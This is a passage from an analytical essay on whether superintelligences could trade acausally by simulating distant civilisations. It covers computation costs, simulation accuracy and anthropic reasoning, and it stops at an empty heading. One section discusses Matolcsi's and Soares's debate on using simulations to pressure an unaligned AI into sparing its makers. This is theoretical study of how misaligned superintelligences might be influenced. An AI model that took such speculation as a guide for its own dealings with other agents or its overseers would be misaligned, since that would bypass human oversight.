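In this case the traders already know most of what a survey has to discover. They know that the others exist, roughly how many there are and what values they started with. They may also have the designs of the others' machines. They need to simulate only what happened after the probes separated, not the origin of life or billions of years of evolution. Each also knows that the others have the same kind of information about it.

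This example deliberately favours trade. It shows that simulation could support trade between some agents who can no longer communicate, but it doesn't show that simulation would work for civilisations that evolved separately. The factions could also have agreed before departure to serve one another's goals wherever that turned out to be efficient, and built the agreement into their machines. Acausal trade would then add only the gains they hadn't foreseen or couldn't agree on at the time.

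### Heinen's case against trade by simulation

*Universes Out of Sync* (Heinen, 2022) argues that trade of the kind Alexander describes is impossible whether or not the simulations are perfect. Heinen's argument about perfect simulations starts from the claim that they are qualitatively identical to real universes. Since real universes can't communicate, Heinen concludes that a superintelligence can't communicate with its own perfect simulation. It would have to observe the simulation in order to trade, so trade by perfect simulation would be impossible.

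The weak point is the inference that a simulation identical to an out-of-reach universe must also be out of reach. A simulated universe can match a distant one in every internal detail and still run on a computer that its host can inspect. The distant universe is out of the host's reach because of its location, which the simulation doesn't share. Similarly, if two copies of a book have exactly the same words, I can read the one on my desk to learn what is in the one at the bottom of the sea.

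Heinen also observes that what happens in the simulation would change what the host does. This is a more serious difficulty, because the distant partner is trying to predict the host and must now predict how the host will react to what it sees, which leads back to the regress of mutual prediction. Once the host speaks to a simulated superintelligence, the simulation will also stop matching the original, unless the original is having the same conversation with a copy of the host.

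Heinen argues that even a slight error in a simulation will make the simulated universe diverge from the real one. The errors will grow, and nobody can detect them without observing the other universe. A simple superintelligence would also fall behind when simulating a more complex one. To prevent this, all superintelligences would have to limit their own complexity, but they couldn't agree on a limit without the trade that the limit is supposed to make possible.

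These objections count against Alexander's picture of perfectly synchronised parallel negotiations, but much less against a survey. A climate model can give the right frequency of storms over a century without predicting the weather on any particular day, and a set of simulated histories could give the right proportion of each type of civilisation even if no run matched a real one. Nor does it matter for a survey if a simulation takes ten times as long as the history it represents. But errors that push every run in the same direction would distort the proportions, and Heinen is right that the simulators would have no distant universe to check their results against.

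### Free-riders

There are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each trader studies a sample and bases its favours on the statistics. As a reply to Davidson points out, a civilisation could then benefit from others that never simulated it in particular, while doing nothing in return. If enough civilisations did this, trade might break down, a problem that simulating everyone would avoid.

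According to the same discussion, sampling need not let anyone escape notice. If every civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated by a million others on average, however many there are. They could all help a civilisation they have simulated only if they see it help those it has simulated itself. A free-rider would then lose the help of everyone who had simulated it.

The average conceals some variation, because simulators may prefer rich or common types and rarely sample the rest. The rule also conflicts with stopping each run before the simulated civilisation locks in its deals. The host would have to continue the run until that civilisation was running simulations to see how it treats its own simulated partners, and this would bring the extra computation and dangers that stopping early was meant to avoid.

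Another suggestion is that the host add itself to the simulated civilisation's sample, so that each is sure to know about the other. But this changes only the simulated copy's sample, and the original civilisation would help the host only if the host happened to appear in the original's own sample.

### Whether anyone needs to simulate origins

Superintelligences might be able to predict one another without studying where they came from. *Our Reality* lists this as one reason its thesis might be false, since game theory might lead all superintelligences to behave similarly. One commenter would prepare for an unknown opponent by studying advanced game theory and building weapons instead of simulating the opponent's ancestors. In Alexander's story, for example, the newcomer predicts its elder's policy entirely from their shared situation. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that agents can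 reason about each other far more efficiently with arguments or formal proofs than with nested simulations.

Game theory is better at predicting how agents pursue their goals than at predicting what the goals are. It might show that all superintelligences keep agreements, avoid wasteful wars and use the same bargaining rule, but not whether they want paperclips or happiness, which a trader has to know before it can do them a favour. So if the objection is right, a simulator has less to find out, but it still has to study origins unless superintelligences also converge on the same values, in which case they would have much less reason to trade.

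Another commenter on *Our Reality* suggested that simulators might use histories like ours to find out whether advanced civilisations converge on the same values or decision theory. This would be worth knowing before starting a larger survey, because if, say, a few hundred very different species all arrived at one decision theory, later runs could skip that question and concentrate on values.

A less detailed model might also suffice. Engineers don't simulate cars or aircraft molecule by molecule, because materials behave regularly enough for simpler models to work. The resources needed to simulate Earth in full might be enough to run vastly more histories in simplified form, each accurate enough to predict roughly what kind of superintelligence would result. Some defenders of simulation accept much of this, and would model the physical world only as closely as its inhabitants examine it.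 They might also simulate only the most influential people's brains in detail.

Engineers can base a simplified model of a car on real cars and test it against them, but a civilisation that has never observed another has only its own history to draw on. A modest number of detailed simulations could supply some of the missing cases. If a simple model correctly predicted the results of detailed simulations that its designers hadn't used to build it, they could trust it with millions of similar cases and run detailed simulations only for species or planets unlike any it had handled before.

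## What limits the accuracy of simulation

### The cost of a simulated history

How much a simulator has to simplify depends on how much computation a detailed history requires. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the computation needed to simulate all of human history well enough that the people inside would notice nothing wrong. He expected most of it to go to simulating brains. He assumes that about 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years each, and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The lower figure is extrapolated from a piece of the retina whose function engineers have reproduced, and the higher one is based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. Bostrom gives a total of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, although his inputs multiply to about ten times as much.

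The difference hardly matters, because he also cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Even with the higher total, such a computer could simulate human history in about 15 microseconds.

But this history starts with humans already on the planet. A trader who wants to find unknown species must also simulate how they evolved. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates the computing power this would take, as part of asking whether engineers could produce intelligence by rerunning evolution on a computer. It assumes that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has about 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, and multiplies by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating each neuron takes about 1 operation per second in a crude model that treats groups of neurons together, and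 about 10¹⁰ in a model that follows the separate parts of each cell.

To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second for the whole year, though their inputs give about 10³⁴ at the low end. The table uses totals calculated from their inputs.

| What the computer does | Operations | Time on a planet-sized computer |
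|---|---|---|
| Simulates the brains of everyone who has lived | 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ | 15 nanoseconds to 15 microseconds |
| Simulates a billion years of nervous systems | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 0.3 seconds to 100 years |
| Performs one operation for each atom in the Earth | 10⁵⁰ | 4 years |

A civilisation that controlled many galaxies could provide the computation in the second row many times over. With a billion planet-sized computers, it could run a million of the most computationally demanding evolutionary histories in about five weeks.

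Shulman and Bostrom's figures, however, count neurons and leave out bodies, the environment and the three billion or so years of life before nervous systems. The environment could easily take more computation than the brains. If the simulator used as much computation on the environment as on all the neurons under the least demanding model, each square metre of the Earth's surface would get about 20 billion operations per simulated second. That might be enough for weather, terrain and moving bodies, but it is far too little for chemistry, since a gram of water contains about 3 × 10²² molecules.

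Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid much of the computation needed to simulate evolution by selecting only for intelligence, in a simple artificial environment that leaves out things like the contest between parasites and immune systems. They say this might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A trader can use few of these shortcuts because it wants to know what evolved species come to value, and parasites, early death and scarce food may all affect that.

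Failed runs increase the computation needed. Shulman and Bostrom describe a possibility in which only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces human-level intelligence. No feasible amount of blind simulation would then find a second technological species. The earlier hard-steps example, in which a planet has one chance in four million of completing four steps in time, is more manageable because the simulator can copy each partial success. It would need about 20 runs to see the first step, 40 copies of that success to see the second, 60 copies of the next to see the third, and 80 to see the fourth. That is about 200 partial runs instead of four million full ones. But every species found from that one early success would share the same early history.

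Energy should not prevent simulations that model only neurons. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. If a computer working at that limit erased 100 bits per operation, the most computationally demanding rerun of evolution would use about as much energy as the Sun gives off in four weeks.

Following every atom would take far too much computation. If a computer erased one bit for each of the Earth's atoms every femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), simulating a billion years would take about 10⁶¹ joules, dozens of times the energy equivalent of the Milky Way's entire mass. Colder computers, or ones that rarely erase information, would need less. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) suggests that following every atom in the observable universe in real time might take more than 10⁸⁰ operations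 per second, the output of 10³⁸ planet-sized computers.

Simulated civilisations may also run simulations of their own, and the host has to supply the computing power for all of them. Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, calls this the hanging problem, because a computer that tried to simulate itself in full would never finish. If a host ran 1,000 histories and each simulated civilisation did the same, the host would have to compute a million more. Greene thinks the host might end such runs, as programmers do when a program exhausts a computer's memory. It could instead alter the simulated people so that they never wanted to run simulations, but then the results might no longer be relevant to the question. This would be a serious loss for a trader, since civilisations that study distant partners are the ones it most wants to understand.

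### What coarse simulation saves and risks

Leaving out what nobody in the simulation can see saves the most computation. Bostrom would omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looked through a microscope. Simulated computers would need more care, because their users could check the results. If someone noticed a flaw, the simulator could edit that person's memory, or rewind a few seconds and avoid the problem.

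A simulator might also use less computation to simulate brains. One commenter on *Our Reality* suggests that a trillion operations per second, or perhaps a hundred times more, might capture a brain's decisions well enough, given how uncertain it is which organisms evolve. These figures are at or below the bottom of Bostrom's range.

These methods might keep the simulated people from noticing anything odd, but a trader also needs the survey to be accurate. A plague can begin with a mutation in a virus that nobody is watching. A simulator that fills in microscopic events only when somebody looks must still make such plagues happen at the right rate, or the survey will include too many or too few of the civilisations they shape. Greene likewise warns that a simulation used for research can't produce useful data if it departs far from physical law.

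A coarse model can also give the right results for the wrong reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. A program trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

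Designers could adjust a coarse model until it reproduced human history, but many different models would fit that history equally well and make different predictions about a species that lays thousands of eggs or lives for a thousand years. Even for brains, which researchers can examine directly, Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings of neural activity often aren't enough to determine a model's parameters. No one yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, though they may include chemicals that change how neurons respond. A model without those chemicals might correctly predict that a species builds bridges but be wrong about how much it cares for strangers.

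Coarse runs can still help if the simulator checks them against detailed ones. Suppose a detailed model finds that 30 per cent of civilisations would trade, while a coarse model finds 35 per cent. A thousand detailed runs have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A million coarse runs reduce this to 0.05 points, but their estimate is still 5 points too high.

To combine the two, the simulator can run both models from the same 1,000 starting points and subtract the average difference from the coarse result. If the coarse model wrongly predicts trade in 6 per cent of these pairs and wrongly rules it out in 1 per cent, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Matching that precision with detailed runs alone would take about 3,100 of them. The correction can only bring the coarse model into line with the detailed one, so any mistakes in the detailed model remain.

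### How many histories are enough

The 3/N limit from failed searches of galaxies also applies to simulated histories. If a type never appears in a million independent runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three civilisations in a million are of that type. Histories that branch from a common past are not independent, so the same number of them gives a weaker limit.

Missing a rare type usually does a trader little harm, unless that type is very rich. Suppose that two civilisations in a million belong to a type with 100,000 times the resources of the rest. That type holds about 17 per cent of all resources, yet a million runs have a 14 per cent chance of never producing it. Differences of this size are quite possible, since one civilisation may fill millions of galaxies while another never leaves its planet.

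Many rare types could also matter together. Statisticians can estimate the combined share of types that haven't appeared by counting those that have appeared exactly once, a method I. J. Good published in 1953 based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a million runs produced 50,000 types that appeared only once, about 5 per cent of civilisations (50,000 divided by a million) probably belong to types that haven't appeared. A trader would then have an estimate of the share of civilisations it was missing, but wouldn't know what they wanted.

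Measuring how common a rare type is takes many more runs than finding one example. To estimate its frequency to within about a tenth of the true value, a simulator needs roughly 100 examples, which means 100 million runs for a type that makes up one civilisation in a million. Common types need far fewer runs, and ten thousand are enough to estimate a 30 per cent share to within about one percentage point. Greene similarly says of historical research that simulating the First World War once could be enough for entertainment, but learning its causes would take a very large number of runs with different starting conditions.

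Running more simulations does not correct errors in the model. Suppose that 30 per cent of real civilisations have some trait but the simulator's model produces it 38 per cent of the time. After 100 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 28 to 48 per cent, which includes the true figure. After 10,000 runs, it would be 37 to 39 per cent, which excludes the true figure, so the simulator would be more confident of a wrong answer.

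Running several different models can reveal some of the error that comes from their assumptions. If three models put the frequency of a trait at 20, 38 and 55 per cent, a standard error of half a point in any one of them greatly understates the uncertainty. But a civilisation that has studied only its own planet may build the same mistake into every model, for example by assuming that oxygen always takes as long to build up as it did there.

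There is also a dispute about how closely even a powerful simulator could approach the true proportions.

### Plausible civilisations and real ones

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that a successful future civilisation simulate less fortunate ones and reward any superintelligence there that spares its makers. Nate Soares had objected to a similar idea, arguing that the simulators wouldn't know which superintelligences to deal with. Some might want paperclips, others might want giant gold obelisks, and there are a vast number of other possible goals.

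In an exchange with Matolcsi, Soares illustrated the difficulty with a gas that was compressed into the corner of a chamber long ago and has since spread out. It is easy to write down an arrangement of particles that looks like the gas today, but far harder to write down one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards, as the real arrangement would. If the gas had only 100 particles and had started in one half of the chamber, about one in 10³⁰ of the plausible arrangements would return to that half.

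Starting the calculation a little earlier hardly helps. Ten minutes ago the gas was slightly more compressed, but nearly all the arrangements that looked right then would also fail to return to the corner. Soares thinks the same is true of civilisations. A simulator could easily invent realistic-looking planets, species and superintelligences, but physical law actually produces almost none of them. The simulator would have to start near the big bang to do much better.

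Inaccuracy affects trade because the simulator has to divide what it offers among all the agents it considers plausible. If its estimate contains N bits of inaccuracy, what it can offer a particular real agent is reduced by a factor of 2^N. With 10 bits, the agent gets about a thousandth of what it would get from an accurate simulator. With 100 bits, it gets about 10⁻³⁰ of that amount, which is roughly a hundred-millionth of a star if the simulator has 10²² stars to give away.

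### What counts as inaccuracy

Soares measures the simulators' inaccuracy in three ways during the exchange: by the entropy of their estimate, by its cross-entropy with the true distribution, and by how much its entropy exceeds that of the true distribution. Soares uses the letter N for only the first two. To distinguish the three measures, let p be the true share of each kind of agent and q the share the simulators estimate.

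- Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how spread out the true distribution is. If there are four equally common kinds of agent, it is 2 bits. The simulator's own estimate has an entropy too, with q in place of p.
- Cross-entropy, −Σ p log₂ q, measures how unlikely the real agents are, on average, according to the simulator's estimate.
- Excess entropy, Σ p log₂(p/q), is the cross-entropy minus the true entropy. It is zero only when the estimate is exactly right.

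Only excess entropy measures inaccuracy. A wide variety of real agents is not an obstacle in itself, because more agents are giving as well as receiving. Suppose there are four real agents, all of different kinds, and each divides a budget equally among the four kinds. Each agent then receives a quarter of all four budgets, which adds up to one full budget.

Now suppose the four can't tell which agents are real and spread their budgets evenly over 4,096 plausible kinds. Each real agent gets 1/4,096 of every budget, or 1/1,024 of a budget in total, and the rest of the budgets goes towards the goals of agents that don't exist. The true entropy is still 2 bits, the cross-entropy is 12, and the excess entropy is 10. Excess entropy gives the correct penalty, since 2^−10 is 1/1,024, while cross-entropy would overstate it by a factor of four.

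A simulator with perfect physics and unlimited computing power could in principle reduce the excess entropy to zero. The true entropy would remain high, because quantum chance would still produce an enormous variety of real civilisations. In the gas example, the simulator's estimate covers a larger set of equally likely arrangements than the true distribution does, so the excess entropy equals the difference between the two distributions' entropies. This isn't true in general.

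### Whether a real agent knows that it is real

Matolcsi replies that the real agent is as ignorant as the simulators. It can't calculate what happens after the big bang either, so it can't check that its own world is one that physics produces. Suppose that half of all civilisations keep control of the superintelligence they build, and that each of these simulates two civilisations that fail. There are then two simulated failures for every real one, so a young superintelligence whose makers have failed should assign a probability of two-thirds to being in a simulation. Learning the strength of gravity or how many eyes its makers have should not change this, because it would find these details equally surprising whether or not it was simulated.

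Another of Matolcsi's examples has only two superintelligences, one simulated and one real, with different goals. Neither knows which it is. If the simulated one gives up a planet, it will receive ten real ones, while the real one would just lose a planet. If each thinks it equally likely to be either one, it can expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 planets by giving one up, so both do, even though the simulators never produced anything like the real superintelligence.

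Soares answers that the example works only because someone has told the two superintelligences that no others exist. Without that information, an agent would find that physical law and a simple beginning explain its world well. The simulation hypothesis needs the same explanation plus the further fact that the simulators chose this agent from about 2^N possible ones. The agent should therefore consider simulation about 2^N times less likely. The simulators could make up for this only by running exponentially many simulations, and they wouldn't have enough planets to reward all of those agents.

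Matolcsi objected that picking out a planet that has a computer running the simulation takes no more information than picking out the agent's own planet. Soares agreed that this would be true if the simulators had only one simulation they could run.

Soares calls one step of the argument inelegant. The agent can't do the calculation that would show whether its world is real, so it assumes the answer is yes. Merely possible agents would make the same assumption and be wrong, but since they don't exist, nobody makes the mistake. Soares adds that we still lack a theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should reason. Neither side persuaded the other, and both were willing to bet $100 on the verdict of a panel of judges.

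Bostrom suggests testing the belief that one is simulated by asking who would win if everyone bet on it. In Matolcsi's first example, two-thirds of the failed civilisations' superintelligences would win by betting that they were simulated, which supports Matolcsi. But if Soares is right about the size of N, almost all the winners would have goals that no real agent has. A real superintelligence that cooperated would give up a planet, and the simulators would do almost nothing for its particular goal in return.

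Matolcsi's reply may therefore explain why a real agent would cooperate, depending on how agents should reason about their own position. But it does not make the simulators' estimate more accurate, so a trader who wants to benefit real agents still faces the penalty.

### Individuals and clusters

The penalty is so large because the simulators in Soares's scenario are looking for particular agents. A trader who deals with Ngo's broad clusters of civilisations needs to know only how common each cluster is. Similarly, a plausible arrangement of gas particles almost never matches the real one, but it has the right temperature and pressure, which are enough for many purposes.

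Suppose there are three clusters with true shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the simulator estimates 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. This is a bad estimate, since it confuses the most common cluster with the rarest. If the simulator divides its favours according to its estimate, the first cluster gets 0.4 times what an accurate simulator would give it, the second gets the right amount, and the third gets 2.5 times as much as it should. The excess entropy is

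0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.2) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.4 bits,

which corresponds to a typical factor of 2^−0.4, or about 0.76.

| | True entropy | Entropy of the estimate | Cross-entropy | Excess entropy | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four real agents, exact estimate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Four real agents among 4,096 plausible ones | 2 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 1/1,024 |
| Three clusters, two shares swapped | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.88 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

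In the last row, the true distribution and the estimate have the same entropy, so comparing their entropies would not reveal the error. The factor of 0.76 is a geometric mean, weighted by the true shares. The ordinary weighted average is exactly 1, because the third cluster gains as much as the first loses. The simulator has misdirected 30 per cent of its favours, but all of them still go to agents that exist. A simulator looking for individuals wastes nearly all of its favours on agents that don't exist.

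Small errors become large when a trader needs many details to be right at once, because the bits of excess entropy add up across independent details. An error as bad as the one in the three-cluster example, repeated across 250 independent details of an agent's goals, would come to about 99 bits, close to the 100 bits that reduce an offer to 10⁻³⁰ of its size. Grouping agents into clusters can reduce the excess entropy and never increases it, since grouping removes every error about how agents differ within a cluster.

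Sampling error is also a minor problem for clusters. With three common clusters and 1,000 independent runs, it would typically add only about 0.001 bits of error, so an error of 0.4 bits would almost certainly come from a bad model.

A trader can still do badly by overlooking a cluster. If it estimates a share of zero for a cluster that exists, the excess entropy is infinite, however small the cluster. This exaggerates the harm, since the other clusters still get their favours, but the overlooked cluster gets nothing. The trader can limit the damage by reserving a little for clusters its simulations haven't produced. For example, if the true shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an estimate of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 has an excess entropy of about 0.65 bits and a typical factor of 0.64.

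This helps only if members of a cluster want something that a trader can provide without knowing exactly who they are. Suppose a general favour, such as preserving knowledge, is worth a tenth as much to each member as a favour that fits its goals exactly. Multiplying by the factor of 0.76 reduces the general favour's value to about 7.6 per cent of that of a perfectly targeted one. Targeting individuals would be better only if the excess entropy were below about 3.7 bits, and Soares expects it to be far higher. But a general favour may be worth nothing to an agent that cares only about gold obelisks of one exact shape, in which case the full penalty for targeting individuals applies.

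## Correcting for the observer's own position

A civilisation that counts technological species always finds at least one, itself, whether such species are common or extremely rare, because a region without any has nobody to do the counting. Its own existence is therefore biased evidence about how many others there are, and philosophers disagree about how to correct for the bias.

### One species or a thousand

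Suppose a region of a billion planets contains either 1 technological species or 1,000, and a civilisation there considers the two equally likely before taking its own existence into account. If it sent a probe to a random planet and found a technological species, the odds would shift to 1,000 to 1 in favour of the larger number, because the chance of that discovery is one in a billion if there is 1 species and one in a million if there are 1,000. But the civilisation's home planet was not chosen at random, since the civilisation could only have appeared on a planet that produced a technological species.

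Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the civilisation reasons as if it were a random member of the observers who actually exist in its reference class, the group it compares itself with. If that group is technological species, every member finds itself on a planet with a technological species under either hypothesis, so the odds stay even.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an agent reasons as if it were chosen at random from all possible observers. One hypothesis has 1 possible species and the other has 1,000, so the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favor of the larger number, just as they would if the probe had made its discovery.

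Now suppose the civilisation learns that it was the first technological species in its region. This was certain if there is only ever one, but had a probability of one in 1,000 if there are 1,000. Both assumptions shift the odds by that factor:

| | Before learning that it was first | After learning that it was first |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Even | 1,000 to 1 for one species |
| SIA | 1,000 to 1 for 1,000 species | Even |

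Each assumption produces great confidence at one stage, and the standard objections to them are about that confidence.

The objection to SIA is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) gives a version in which physicists don't yet know whether the universe has a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. As they prepare an experiment to find out, a philosopher announces that the larger universe is almost certainly the real one, and offers to bet on it at a trillion trillion to one. It seems absurd that anyone could know this without doing the experiment.

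SSA leads to the Doomsday argument. Suppose about 100 billion humans have lived so far, and the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A random human is 1,000 times as likely to be among the first 100 billion if the total is 200 billion, so SSA favours early extinction by that factor, whatever we know about the actual dangers.

*The Unpresumptuous Philosopher* replies in defense of SIA with a puzzle in which a coin toss decides whether someone wakes once or a great many times, without remembering earlier wakings. It points out that the sleeper must be very sure how the coin landed either before or after learning that this is the first waking. The table shows the same pattern, so excessive confidence alone is a poor reason to choose SSA over SIA.

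Another problem with SSA is that its results depend on the reference class. Suppose the region also has 1,000 species of intelligent animals without technology under both hypotheses. If the civilisation includes them in its class, the chance that a random member is technological is 1 in 1,001 if there is one technological species and 1 in 2 if there are 1,000. The odds are then about 500 to 1 in favour of 1,000 technological species, which is close to what SIA gives. SSA does not specify whether the animals belong in the class.

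The proportions of different types matter more to a trader than their numbers, but the choice between SSA and SIA affects both. Suppose there are either 1,000 species, half of which are the trader's own type, or 10,000, a tenth of which are. Under SSA, the trader compares the proportions, a half and a tenth, and favours the smaller population by 5 to 1. Under SIA, it compares the numbers of species like its own, 500 and 1,000, and favours the larger population by 2 to 1. Starting from even odds, the trader should expect its type to make up 43 per cent of species under SSA and 23 per cent under SIA. If the total population were the same under both hypotheses, SSA and SIA would give the same result.

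### What the choice does to real estimates

Finnveden applied SIA to the empty sky in a 2019 analysis, and the Center on Long-Term Risk later replicated the main result. Finnveden estimated f, the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce a civilisation able to spread between galaxies, by breaking it into three factors: the fraction of planets where life appears, the fraction of those where it becomes intelligent, and the fraction of intelligent species that spread. The starting estimate for the first factor had a median of one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

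Finnveden calculates that about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets could have produced a civilisation whose probes, travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light, would have reached our galaxy by now. Apparently none did. As in the galaxy surveys, the probability of seeing none is (1 − f)^N, where N is now the number of planets and f is the chance that any one of them produces such a civilisation. This probability is close to zero if f is above about 10⁻¹⁵ and close to one if f is below 10⁻²⁰. The absence of probes therefore rules out high values of f but barely distinguishes between low ones. On this evidence alone, we are probably the only civilisation for a very long way.

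The self-indication assumption (SIA) changes the result because it gives more weight to hypotheses on which more civilisations like ours exist. Doubling f, the fraction of planets that produce intelligent life, doubles the weight, until f is so high that we would be unlikely to see no other civilisations. Together, the two effects favour values of f just below that level. Finnveden's median estimate of f was 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷, at which we should expect about 0.7 civilisations to have reached us already.

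The starting estimate has little effect on this figure. If that estimate is roughly flat across the relevant orders of magnitude, multiplying it by f and then by the probability of an empty sky gives an exponential distribution with a median of 0.69/N, or 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷. When Finnveden raised the starting median from one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ to one appearance of life per planet, the final median rose only from 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷.

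Finnveden then simulated how civilisations would spread through space from the Big Bang until planets had almost stopped forming. On average, our descendants would be first to reach only 5 per cent of the space accessible to them, and without us, others would eventually have reached 64 per cent of that 5 per cent. The second figure ranged from about 49 to 81 per cent under different assumptions. The lowest and highest values came from changing when planets form and how long civilisations take to appear on them.

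These results leave out the possibility, strongly favoured by SIA, that intelligent life arises on most suitable planets but almost never spreads. The sky would still be empty, and there would be vastly more civilisations like ours. Finnveden excluded this possibility by assuming that at least one intelligent species in 10,000 spreads, because a civilisation confined to its own star can do little about the distant future. An acausal trader can't ignore such civilisations so easily, since together they might still hold a significant share of resources, and their values may differ from those of civilisations that spread.

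The Center's model extends Hanson and colleagues' work on grabby civilisations and can be used to compare the two assumptions directly. It has eight uncertain parameters, including the number and difficulty of hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, and the fraction of civilisations that become grabby. The Center updated its estimates of all eight using when we appeared, how long Earth has been and will remain habitable, and the absence of visible grabby civilisations. It did this with three sets of starting estimates. The table gives the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

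| | Life fairly easy | Middle estimate | Life very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| SSA, compared with civilisations at our stage | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, compared with all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The choice between SSA and SIA matters far more here than any disagreement about biology. It also matters more than the choice of reference class, though a very different class could change that.

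The SSA results depend heavily on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they can, most civilisations should appear there in the distant future. That would make us unusual, and SSA counts against hypotheses that make us unusual. When the Center started with only a 0.3 per cent probability that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, SSA raised it to 55 per cent, and the probability that we are alone was still 58 per cent. This is a strong conclusion about distant planets that nobody has examined, so it should trouble defenders of SSA who object to the Presumptuous Philosopher.

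The Center also uses this point against Hanson and colleagues, who inferred from our early arrival that grabby civilisations will cut short the time in which others can appear. They estimated the number of hard steps by comparing us with life on planets like Earth, but judged us early by comparing us with all advanced life. According to the Center, if they had compared us with all advanced life throughout, our early arrival would have been evidence against the combination of many hard steps and long-lived planets that makes us look early. They would then have had less need for grabby civilisations to explain our early arrival.

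This disagreement matters to a trader because the frequency of expanding civilisations affects how resources are distributed. If they are common, each will run into neighbours and have to stop. If they are very rare, each can take nearly everything it can reach, so the few that expand will have far more resources than those that stay at home.

### Choosing without a probability of location

A civilisation may not need to decide between SSA and SIA. Armstrong proposes anthropic decision theory, which assigns no probability to being one observer rather than another. An agent uses only the probability that someone outside each possible world would assign to that world, then chooses the action with the best results, counting the effects of every decision linked to its own.

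Suppose a machine flips a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The two people created after tails will make the same choice, so if they buy, they make a combined profit of £2(1 − x). A person who buys after heads loses £x.

Someone who wants to maximise total welfare should buy at a price of x pounds if ½ × 2(1 − x) is greater than ½ × x, which is true for any price below two-thirds of a pound. Someone who cares about average welfare counts the profit after tails as only 1 − x, because it is averaged over two people, and should pay no more than half a pound. Someone who ignored the link between the decisions would reach the first price using SIA and the second using SSA. Armstrong derives both prices from the same probability of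 a half by changing only what the buyer values.

In the example of 1 or 1,000 species, suppose each species can buy a similar coupon that pays one unit of resources if there are 1,000. If their decisions are linked, a species that cares about the total should pay up to 1,000/1,001 of a unit, while one that cares about the average should pay up to half. The Presumptuous Philosopher also looks less strange. A philosopher who wants to maximise total winnings should bet at enormous odds, because a trillion trillion philosophers will win the same bet in the larger universe. In Armstrong's treatment, one who cares only about his own winnings would accept only even odds.

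The reference class problem returns as the question of whose welfare to include. If the person who cares about average welfare also counts ten bystanders in the average, the most she should pay rises from 50p to about 65p, and it approaches two-thirds of a pound as she counts more. But whom to include is at least a question about what she wants rather than about what is true.

The method depends on the same kind of reasoning as superrationality. Armstrong calls a belief about how two agents' decisions are related "self-confirming" if it comes true whenever both hold it. Two copies will choose alike whatever they believe, so the belief that they will choose alike is self-confirming and the belief that they will choose differently is not. Under anthropic decision theory, an agent should adopt self-confirming beliefs with any other agent willing to do the same, which a causal decision theorist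 would refuse to do.

Distant species are not copies, and their decisions may be linked only in some situations. In one of Armstrong's examples, each buyer has an even chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than its payout. The buyers can still count on deciding alike when the price is clearly low or high, but not in the narrow range where the extra 5p could change a buyer's decision. Agents with different goals must also agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation, and Armstrong leaves that problem open.

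An acausal trader that already accounts for linked decisions should be careful about adding SIA. In the species example, SIA makes a population of 1,000 a thousand times as likely as a population of one, and the linked decisions multiply the total effect of each choice by a thousand. A trader that cares about total welfare and uses both would act as if the odds were a million to one. A trader using anthropic decision theory counts the thousand species only once.

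The Center applied this approach to its model and found that agents who care about total welfare should give only 0.2 per cent of the weight in their decisions to worlds where we are alone, while those who care about average welfare should give such worlds between 70 and 94 per cent. These weights also reflect how much a civilisation could achieve in each kind of world, so they are not probabilities. Interaction with other civilisations can change them. Even someone who cares about total welfare may do better to plan for a universe without neighbours if those neighbours would probably fight over everything they could reach. If trade could bring large gains, someone who cares about average welfare may do better to plan for a universe with many neighbours.

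### Whether the estimator is in a simulation

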